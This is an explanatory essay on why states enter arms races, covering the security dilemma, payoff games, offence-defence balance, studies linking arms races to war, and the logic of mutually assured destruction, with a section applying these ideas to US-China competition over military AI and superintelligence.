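# Arms races, mutual deterrence and military AI: when competition is rational and whether a treaty can end it

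## The argument and the concepts it uses

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Arms races are expensive and can leave every participant in more danger than before, so historians and political scientists have long asked why governments enter them. Some explanations focus on causes within the state, such as lobbying by arms makers, officers who want bigger budgets, and leaders who misread their rivals. Another explanation, common among realist scholars of international relations, is that external circumstances cause the race, and each government may be choosing well given those circumstances. The same reasoning now appears in debates about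 artificial intelligence (AI), where officials and analysts argue over whether the United States and China are in a race and whether either could safely leave it.

The argument has four steps:

1. No authority stands above states that can enforce their agreements or protect them from each other.
2. Each state therefore has to judge its rivals mainly by what they are able to do, since it cannot be sure what they intend now or will intend later.
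3. Given that, arming can be the best choice open to each state, even though all of them would be better off if none armed.
4. So the race ends only if the conditions that made arming the best choice change.

Realists accept that the conclusion is conditional. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz granted that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumed have changed. The open questions are which changes are fundamental enough to have this effect and whether governments can bring them about deliberately.

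### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements, not chaos. States trade, sign treaties and often keep them, but a state whose partner breaks a treaty has no higher authority to enforce it. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, as a result, a policy that would benefit every state if all followed it may bring disaster on a state whose partners do not. Even states content with what they have can therefore end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Having trustworthy leaders today helps only a little, because they cannot bind their successors.

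The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a higher authority fear attack, so they acquire more power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem in 1951. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz thought that fear set groups against each other in a structure of conflict, while Butterfield traced the fear to people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives look from outside. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming the dilemma. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of his thought. Later writers are still divided on this, and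 anyone who expects an arms treaty to work has to agree with Herz at least partly.

Most scholars now use Jervis's definition of a security dilemma, a situation in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure. The problem is rare inside a country, where householders can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe, but it is common between countries. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

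Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why governments fall back on judging capabilities. The first is that weapons are ambiguous. A missile shield looks defensive, but a state that also has the missiles to strike first could use the shield to weaken retaliation by whatever forces survived. The second is that no government can fully know what another is thinking, especially one that keeps secrets and sometimes deceives. Many planners conclude that states, in the words of the political scientist Barry Posen, "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

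That is too strong as a description of how all states behave. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. So governments do judge each other's motives and act on those judgments. The argument requires only the weaker claim that they cannot rely on those judgments when a mistake would be ruinous. Motives also determine which policy makes sense. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which the standard prescription is to deter, from insecure states, which act out of fear that a show of strength may increase.

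Some arms races therefore do not involve a security dilemma. Saideman's *Why I Don't Study Arms Races* used the security dilemma to explain why China's neighbours were buying submarines as the Chinese navy grew. A reader replied that the neighbours might be right about China's intentions. If so, the purchases did not result from a misunderstanding, and reassurance would not have slowed them.

### Measuring a race, and deterring a rival

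Claims about the effects of arms races are hard to test when the term is used loosely. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, proposed identifying an arms race numerically, by abnormal growth in military spending on both sides at once. He fitted a smooth curve to each major power's spending, took the curve's rate of increase before a dispute, and multiplied the two rivals' rates together. The product is large only when both powers' spending is growing rapidly. If one power's spending grows by 20 per cent a year and the other's by 1 per cent, the product is 20; if both grow by 10 per cent, it is 100.

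Of 28 disputes that followed a race in this sense, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) recounts how critics attacked both the index and the choice of disputes. The index shows only that two build-ups coincided, so it would count two states that were each arming against somebody else. States that expect a war will also arm for it, in which case the build-up is a symptom of the conflict and not its cause. Wallace claimed at a minimum that races give early warning of escalation, and the figures support this claim much better than the claim that races cause escalation.

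States can also arm to prevent a war. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor's expected loss exceed its gain. The expected loss is the damage the actor would suffer multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If an attack would bring a gain worth 10 and retaliation would do damage worth 100, any chance of retaliation above 10 per cent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. A threat of great damage can therefore deter even when it is fairly unlikely to be carried out. Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a surprise attack.

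### The six security conditions

Security conditions are the facts a state must take as given when it decides how to arm. Anarchy is one of them, but every state faces it, so it cannot explain why some rivals race and others do not. Relative power could help explain the difference, but in GW Research (2012), a university magazine, the political scientist Charles Glaser called it a grave mistake to consider power alone. Distance, water and nuclear weapons can each protect a state from a much richer adversary. Jervis's account also includes what states can observe, what they know of each other's motives, and how long they can safely wait.

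The speeds in the table are rough judgements. A government that must decide this year has to treat nearly all of these conditions as fixed, while one planning for the next decade can try to change several of them.

| Condition | Why it matters to the choice | Can states alter it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer above states | A promise lasts only as long as the state that made it wants to keep it | Not on any timescale relevant to policy |
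| Relative power | It affects who would win a race or a war | Over years or decades through growth and industry; faster by gaining or losing allies |
| Offence-defence balance (whether attacking or defending is easier or cheaper) | Where attack is easier, a small lead is more dangerous | Geography hardly at all; weapons and their deployment over years |
| What states can observe | A state that can see cheating can afford to wait for it | Fairly fast once rivals agree to inspection; slower where inspectors need new methods |
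| What states know of rivals' motives | It separates a frightened rival from a greedy one | Slowly for the better, since trust takes years; overnight for the worse |
| Time to respond | It decides whether a state can arm after its rival does | Over months or years, through reserves and protected forces; new technology can shorten it unasked |

Jervis illustrates the value of time with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, when both wanted to keep the settlement of 1815. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal himself and still stop him. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and would already be in grave danger by then. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere early in other states' affairs, which Britain rejected.

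States sometimes change a condition in a rival's favour out of self-interest. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to strike first. The drawback is that such a rival is also harder to coerce.

### How to read a payoff table

A simple game can show how these conditions affect a state's choice to arm. Two states, A and B, each choose either restraint or arming. A payoff is a number or rank for how good an outcome is for a state. T is a state's payoff when it alone arms, C when both show restraint, R when both arm, and S when it shows restraint while its rival arms. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

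| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | C, C | S, T |
| **A arms** | T, S | R, R |

A's best response to a given choice by B is the option that gives A the higher payoff in that column. A compares C with T if B restrains itself, and S with R if B arms. A strategy is dominant if it is the best response whatever the other side does. An equilibrium is a cell in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its choice alone.

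The equilibrium depends on how each state ranks these four outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma the order from best to worst is T, C, R, S. Because T beats C and R beats S, arming is dominant for both states, and the only equilibrium is mutual racing, which both like less than mutual restraint. In an assurance game the order is C, T, R, S. Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Jervis illustrates this game with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but each will chase a passing rabbit if he doubts the others. A state in that position arms out of doubt, so better information could be enough to stop it, whereas information alone would not change a state's choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

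The security conditions set the payoffs and the expectations. S is less bad for a state that could survive being cheated. An easily defended border lowers T, because the side with more arms can do little with them. Good inspection makes each side more confident that the other is showing restraint.

Governments have reasoned this way, though not always well. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building. It covered T, S and R but, as Jervis points out, not C, the outcome in which neither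 side built. Without C, a reader cannot tell whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. If the advantage of building alone was worth less than the railway cost, Britain's best outcome was for neither side to build.

### What "rational" means

In this argument, a policy is rational if it is the best means to a state's ends given its beliefs. A rational policy can therefore serve bad ends or rest on false beliefs. In the 1930s, many British leaders believed that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Conciliation was a sensible response to that belief, but in Jervis's judgement it helped destroy Europe.

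A rational arms build-up can still risk war. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, distinguishes rational arming from suboptimal arming. Arming is rational when a state's security environment requires it, meaning that the alternatives are worse even after counting the war that arming might provoke. A suboptimal build-up fits the environment badly, so it leaves the state less secure and makes war needlessly likely. To be rational in this sense, a policy must suit the state's actual situation, which is a stricter test than consistency with the state's own beliefs. Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma will tend to fail this test. Jervis observes that they count money as the only cost of arms, overlook the alarm that arms cause, and buy too many.

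Racing is rational for a state only if its other options, including an agreement, are worse. The fact that two states raced does not establish that this was true for either of them.

### Two kinds of agreement and two competitions over AI

Non-proliferation agreements aim to stop more states from acquiring a capability that some already have, while arms limitation agreements cap or cut a capability that rivals already have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example of the first kind, and the Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow on missile numbers are examples of the second. Most members of a non-proliferation treaty have to accept a permanent inequality, so they need to get something in return or face something worse if they refuse. Under arms limitation, each rival needs assurance that the other is not secretly pulling ahead. Because these problems are different,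 success with one kind of agreement is weak evidence about the other.

Talk of an "AI arms race" also conflates two competitions. One is over military AI, which ranges from planning and targeting aids to autonomous weapons and systems linked to nuclear command. The other is to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain.

It is reasonable to doubt that there is a military AI race. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, replied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no such race existed, though military competition in AI still carried risks, including that belief in a race would itself lead competitors to skimp on testing. In an interview with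 Luisa Rodriguez he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence department's budget, and said that the real contest was over which military could adopt the technology successfully. Scharre has a strong case by Wallace's criterion, since an item that small can hardly make total military spending grow abnormally fast. But defence budgets leave out much of the development of AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives this development and that analysts have no agreed measure of who is ahead.

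Officials use the word "race" for both competitions and for ordinary commerce. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, collects examples. Pete Hegseth, as US defence secretary, ordered the integration of AI into various military systems and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. Vice President J. D. Vance warned that pausing AI development for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI, which is a claim about national leadership in the technology as a whole. Evidence for Hegseth's claim would come from military exercises and combat, whereas supporting Vance's would require showing what a lead in general AI is worth and how long it lasts. The payoffs may also differ. An army whose targeting software is two years behind can usually hope to catch up, so its S is bad but bearable. A state that came second in developing superintelligence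 might never catch up if the first such system gave its owner a lasting and decisive advantage.

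## Why arming can be the best choice while conditions stay fixed

While a state's security conditions stay fixed, whether arming is its best choice depends on how it ranks the four outcomes of the arming game, and sometimes on how likely it thinks its rival is to refrain from arming.

### The two games in numbers

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, with A's payoff again listed first.

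| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back as well. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is therefore dominant for A, and for B too, since the table is symmetrical. Both arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

A does better by arming however much it trusts B. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from arming and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from restraint. Arming is ahead by 1 at every value of p, so A should arm even if it is certain that B will not. A promise from B does not change this, because B would gain by breaking it. This reasoning applies when the states play the game only once. If they expect to play again and can detect cheating quickly, fear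 of later retaliation can make restraint worthwhile.

If each state instead likes mutual restraint best, so that C = 4 and T = 3 while R and S stay the same, the states are playing an assurance game.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from arming. The two are equal when p is 0.5, so restraint is the better choice only if A thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. At 60 per cent, the expected payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from arming. At 40 per cent, it is 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from arming.

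The 50 per cent threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. In general, restraint pays when p(C − T) is at least (1 − p)(R − S), or when p is at least (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)]. The sizes of the payoffs therefore matter here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only their order does. Suppose A is so exposed that holding back while B arms would be worth −5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. If A also sees a 15 per cent chance that B is a greedy state that will arm whatever A does, p is at most 85 per cent, so A should arm. B reasons the same way about A and arms too. A fairly small doubt about the other state is enough to make both arm, even though each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

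### What puts two states in one game or the other

Jervis thinks fear of S, the outcome in which a state holds back and its rival does not, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Large states with defensible borders can survive misjudging a rival, so a world of small states would suffer more from anarchy than a world of large ones. Officials in the same government can also disagree about how bad S is, and so about whether to arm. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to cope with a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

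T depends on what a state can gain from a military lead, so it is low if conquered territory would be expensive to garrison and hard to govern. C depends partly on what peace is worth. When Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that the territory now called Djibouti would not join a hostile alliance after independence, a spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already a guarantee, because the territory could not do without the revenue it earned. But Jervis doubts that trade is often enough by itself. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war in 1941.

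R includes the cost of the race and its risk of war. A worse R makes restraint more attractive, up to a point. If R becomes worse than S for both states, they are playing chicken, a game in which each tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

Conditions are most favourable for cooperation when S is bearable and R is bad, because a state can withstand being cheated for a while but still has much to lose if cooperation collapses. Invulnerability is less reassuring when it comes from superiority, because a state that nobody can hurt has little reason to behave well.

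Governments act on their own estimates of these payoffs. After the First World War, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for safety. It kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Jervis thinks this may have caused needless hostility during the 1920s, though he accepts that a state that seeks too little security risks conciliating an aggressor.

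### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the payoffs depend partly on whether weapons favour attack or defence, and on whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The advantage has a cost side and a timing side. Suppose that each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces takes only 50 cents of defence to offset. If A adds $100 million, B restores its security with $50 million, A answers that with $25 million, and so on. The additions shrink towards zero and total about $200 million for both states together. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each addition in this example is larger than the last ($100 million, $120 million, $144 million), and the total grows without limit. Timing matters most in a crisis. Where the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, even a state that wants peace may attack because it fears that its rival is about to.

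Combining the two questions gives four possible worlds. In the table below, a "contented" state wants only to keep what it has.

| Conditions | What they imply for a contented state | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage; offensive and defensive forces look alike | It must arm much as an aggressor would. Races are likely, and crises easily become wars | Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it |
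| Defence has the advantage; forces look alike | It can arm moderately and respond slowly, though its arms will still worry others somewhat | Most periods of history |
| Attack has the advantage; forces are distinguishable | It can buy defensive weapons and watch for a rival's shift to offensive ones. If attack is easy enough, it may still strike first | A hypothetical rivalry based on missile submarines that each side could easily hunt down |
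| Defence has the advantage; forces are distinguishable | It has no reason to race, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys | Europe in the 1900s, if its leaders had understood their own weapons |

Europe appears twice because its leaders were wrong about the technology. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and most governments expected the next war to be the same. They formed alliances in advance, responded sharply to each other's defence budgets and planned to move first. The generals' plans made sense given what they believed, but they were disastrous because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The navies had understood their situation better. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour, so when war broke out each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies attacked.

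Military forces are rarely easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Fortifications look purely defensive, but states usually back them with armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. Ships that hunt submarines can protect merchant convoys, but they can also threaten the submarines a rival relies on for retaliation.

A shift towards defence may not always help. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, and that an intermediate advantage may be worse than a high one. If so, a new weapon or agreement that moved the balance only part of the way towards defence could leave states worse off.

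### Races that stop by themselves

In the two-by-two games, weapons do not accumulate from year to year, and neither state can use them. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, built a model with both features. In each period, two equal states decide simultaneously whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a higher m favours the defender.

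If conquest is valuable enough compared with the cost of building, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. When each has a units, this requires (a + 1)/a to be less than m, the force ratio an attacker needs to win, so a must be greater than 1/(m − 1). If m is 3, they stop at one unit each, because a second unit would give its owner an advantage of only two to one. They stop at two units if m is 2, three if m is 1.5 and eleven if m is 1.1. If m is 1, equal forces are enough for a successful attack, and the states never stop building.

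The difference in cost can be large. Suppose each state has resources worth 10 per period, a unit of arms costs 2, and each state values next period's payoff at 90 per cent of this period's. With m above 2, a state pays for arms only once, so its discounted average payoff is 9.8 per period, compared with 8 in the endless race.

Neither state attacks in any of these examples, so the model gives some support to the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. The model assumes, however, that each side knows what the other wants and can see what it has built. But if attack is easy and both states value conquest highly, the stable level of arms may be so expensive to reach that they prefer to fight immediately.

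Fearon's results for unequal rivals suggest that the size of a build-up is a poor guide to a state's motives. When one state wants territory and the other wants only to be safe, the safety-seeking state builds more on average. It needs arms to deter an attack, while the state that wants territory has no use for a large army that cannot win any.

### Rational and suboptimal arming in the Anglo-German race

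To tell rational arming from suboptimal arming, Glaser has a government start with two material facts. As he explained in GW Research, a state's power relative to its rival affects whether it could win an arms race, while the ease of defending it affects how much it needs to win one. The government also has to consider what the rival wants and what the rival will conclude from the build-up. In practice this gives four tests:

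- Can the state keep up if its rival responds?
- Does it lack forces that it needs for defence or deterrence?
- Will the build-up frighten the rival into steps that leave the state less safe?
- Would some other policy give the same protection at less cost or risk?

To apply the tests fairly, one should use only what the government could have known at the time.

Germany began building a large battle fleet under navy laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it and would therefore take German demands more seriously. Since 1889 Britain had followed a two-power standard, which required its navy to be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed all earlier battleships, including Britain's own, and the two countries then competed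 to build ships of this type.

The German programme does badly on most of the tests. Germany had the shipyards and the steel, but it also had to pay for an army that could face France and Russia, while Britain could put its navy first. Britain responded in 1909 by ordering eight large warships in a single year's programme, and by 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army again. The German fleet also helped push Britain towards France and Russia, with which Britain settled its main colonial disputes in 1904 and 1907. None of this should have greatly surprised the German government, since Britain's two-power standard was public.

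Germany has a better case that it needed a fleet, since the British navy did threaten its colonies and trade. Jervis thinks the British often overlooked this. But a fleet smaller than Britain's could not protect distant colonies or ocean trade, and Germany's survival depended on its army. Mines, submarines and coastal guns would have guarded the German coast and alarmed Britain much less.

Britain had good reason to keep its navy stronger than Germany's. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Britain also imported much of its food, so it could not safely let another navy overtake its own. Its 1909 forecasts of German shipbuilding turned out too high, but holding back would have been much riskier.

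The one-shot prisoner's dilemma therefore describes Germany's position poorly. Germany might well have liked T best, but it had little chance of getting it, because battleships took years to build in yards that foreign observers could watch, and Britain had the money and the motive to respond. Its realistic choice was between mutual restraint (C) and mutual racing (R), and C is better than R even in a prisoner's dilemma.

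Besides the German fleet, Glaser examined the German army's expansion from 1912 to 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars and the American nuclear build-up during the Cold War. He judged nearly all of these policies suboptimal. If most of the famous build-ups were poor responses to security conditions, those conditions alone cannot explain them, and much of the cause must lie inside the states that chose them.

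### Whether arms races lead to war

Criticism has weakened Wallace's finding that disputes usually became wars when they followed an arms race. Critics pointed out that his index, which multiplies the two sides' rates of spending growth, can be high when only one side is arming quickly. If one power's spending grows by 60 per cent a year and its rival's by 2 per cent, the index is 120, but if both grow by 10 per cent, it is only 100. Wallace also counted many pairs of opponents in the world wars as separate cases, and those pairs supplied most of his evidence.

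Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, recoded the serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found no real relationship between mutual build-ups and war. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars began without one. Sample then combined the competing measures of arms races with the competing lists of disputes and found a positive link in every combination she used, though a much weaker one than Wallace's. The table gives one comparison from each author. Diehl ran several versions, so the rate in his row differs slightly from his headline figure.

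| Author | Wars among disputes that followed a race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's comparison, 31 of the 257 disputes became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed a race would be expected to become wars. In fact, 14 did, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. Still, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war.

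The link between mutual build-ups and war also appears among states that already treat each other as strategic rivals. Of 95 confrontations between such rivals that followed a mutual build-up, 20 (21 per cent) became wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8 per cent of the other 2,229 confrontations. These figures count each pair of opponents in a large war separately, so there are fewer independent cases than the totals suggest.

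*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the same pattern to the present, placing the competition over AI within the rivalry between the United States and China, where the historical record is least reassuring. It concludes that this competition could plausibly raise the chance of great-power war, but that any increase is uncertain and possibly modest, partly because a race might end in stable deterrence.

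A much larger recent study points the other way, though it covers military spending in general rather than arms races. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, compared 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 per cent increase, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict 26 per cent of the time, so this is a drop to about 25.5 per cent.

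Civil wars account for that fall. In the country-level data, spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of countries that had been in conflict. When they counted indirect conflict, such as supporting the other state's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in the pair's joint spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower risk of conflict ten years later. But this result rests on at most 61 conflicts, and it is not statistically significant for direct fighting alone. Joint spending can also rise when only one state is arming. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that higher military spending generally brings war, but it is weaker evidence about two rivals responding to each other.

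### Why the correlation cannot settle the cause

Hostility between states can produce both arms races and wars, and this alone could create the pattern that Sample found. Imagine 100 disputes between bitterly hostile states, 80 of which follow an arms race, and 200 between states with milder quarrels, 20 of which follow one. Suppose that 25 per cent of the hostile disputes and 5 per cent of the milder ones end in war, whether or not a race came first. The 100 disputes that follow a race then include 21 wars, and the other 200 include 14. An analyst who could not measure hostility would find war rates of 21 per cent after a race and 7 per cent otherwise, although arming had no effect in this example.

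Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, since some rivals are much more hostile than others. Ioannis Nioutsikos argues in the journal *All Azimuth* that rivalry is too broad to serve as a proxy for the motives that turn two build-ups into an arms race.

Governments also arm because they expect to fight, so an arms race that comes before a war is weak evidence that arming caused it. Benmelech and Monteiro accept that this makes military spending look more dangerous in their figures than it is.

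Another problem is that Wallace, Diehl and Sample all started with disputes, so their samples leave out every challenge that a build-up deterred before it became a dispute. If arming scares off the less determined challengers, the remaining disputes will involve the more determined ones, and a larger share of them will escalate, even though arming has reduced the total number of wars.

The 1930s show how hard it is to separate the causes of a single war. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain hoped to halt the arms race by settling the political grievances behind it, but the Munich agreement of 1938 sped it up. By 1939 Hitler accepted that his rivals had more resources and that time was against him, and he chose to risk a general war. His ambitions explain why the race happened, but the race also helps to explain why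 he went to war in 1939 instead of waiting.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for better theory and for tests of whether the relationship between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. A direct effect might work through a leader's fear of falling behind. Military Strategy Magazine describes a common view that races create urgency and blind leaders to some of their options, and that fear of falling behind drove Germany's key decisions before the First World War. An indirect effect might work through alliances or hardliners' growing influence at home.

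Given Glaser's distinction, blaming a war on a build-up also requires showing that the state had a better policy available and that war would have been less likely under it. An average over many disputes cannot show this, because it mixes states that needed to arm with states that did not.

### Three objections to the argument

Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), distinguish three models of why states arm. In the action-reaction model, each state responds to its rivals, as in the games above. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from within the state, where weapons laboratories want another project, arms firms and their workers want orders, and the armed services compete for money. In the technological imperative model, weapons improve because technology in general improves, so a state has to modernise even if no rival is doing anything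 unusual.

The domestic model is hard to dismiss, and the race it describes can be mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. Take the assurance game, with C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, and suppose that arming also brings each government 1.5 in votes, jobs or support from the armed forces. T rises to 4.5 and R to 3.5. The order is now T, C, R, S, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and arming is dominant. An observer might blame anarchy for the race, when lobbying at home had created the problem. Glaser would call such a race suboptimal for the states, even if it suited their leaders.

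Security conditions still matter on this account. Benmelech and Monteiro report that world military spending rose from the 1950s to the late 1980s and then broadly declined until 2001, as the action-reaction model predicts for the end of the Cold War. Domestic interests may better explain why governments buy particular weapons and are slow to cut them. Which cause dominates matters because an agreement that makes two states safer will do little about a programme that a government keeps for the contracts and votes it brings.

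Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, object that states partly create the conditions they treat as given. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states learn to be enemies or friends from how they treat each other, and that the lack of a higher authority does not by itself make them enemies. He later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones.

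There is evidence that beliefs about an enemy can sustain themselves. Jervis quotes US secretary of state Dean Acheson, who told a 1949 Senate hearing that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would be proof of guilt. But such beliefs can also soften. By the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of US military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive, although the two countries still had no authority above them.

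A realist can accept all of this and reply that no government can change such a relationship alone or quickly. Whoever tries reassurance first will suffer S if the rival is greedy. This reply is weaker for states that could withstand that outcome. Holding back can also reveal a state's motives, because a state that wanted to attack would have more to lose by doing the same. Wendt's example of change was Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who announced large unilateral troop cuts in 1988, while realists tend to stress that the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. New ideas and economic pressure were probably both necessary, and the case cannot show how far the ideas would have gone without the pressure. It does show that a government can change what a rival believes about its motives within a few years.

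The remaining objection is that states may arm because they have poor information and copy each other, which economists call herding. Suppose governments decide one after another whether to buy a new weapon. Each has its own evidence about whether the weapon works, and that evidence is right two times out of three. Each can also see what earlier governments bought, but not why. If the first two buy, the third can infer that both probably had favourable evidence. It should then buy even if its own evidence is unfavourable, since two favourable signs outweigh one unfavourable sign. So should every government after it, because purchases after the first two add no new information. If the weapon is in fact useless, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two governments will both be misled and all the others will follow.

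Every purchase in this example is reasonable, and no buyer needs to fear another. Herding therefore explains the spread of a weapon among many states better than it explains a contest between two rivals that study each other closely. It may also apply to military doctrine. Before 1914, Europe's general staffs mostly based their belief that attack would win on the same few wars, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

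## How mutually assured destruction works and whether the threat is rational

In Fearon's model, two equal rivals stop building once neither could win by attacking. Nuclear weapons can bring even unequal rivals to that point. A state that would lose a war can still make it ruinous for the winner if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do that damage. When two rivals each have this capability against the other, the result is mutually assured destruction (MAD).

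### From the first bombs to McNamara's criterion

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but that after Hiroshima it had to be to avert them. Many people concluded that deterrence would be automatic, since no sane government would attack a state that had the bomb.

Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and argued that a retaliating force must survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and then destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered. If half of the bombers that met each of these five obstacles got past it, about 31 out of 1,000 would complete the mission. A 1959 summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate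 Balance of Terror*, turned his point into a rule to count what would be left after the first blow. It also concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming, but that does not follow, because hiding or dispersing a force can protect it as well as enlarging it can.

The Pentagon sized its nuclear force by what would survive an attack. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, US defence secretary McNamara (1967) used "assured destruction" to mean a second-strike capability that could reliably inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor. He doubted that the Soviet Union was seriously trying to gain the means to disarm the United States, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever Soviet leaders intended.

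He also had to say how much damage was unacceptable. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first set the threshold at the immediate death of 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and the loss of two-thirds of Soviet industry, then later lowered it to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The Pentagon estimated, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy, that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 per cent, so the second hundred would add only 6 and 13 percentage points. Further warheads would add still less for their cost.

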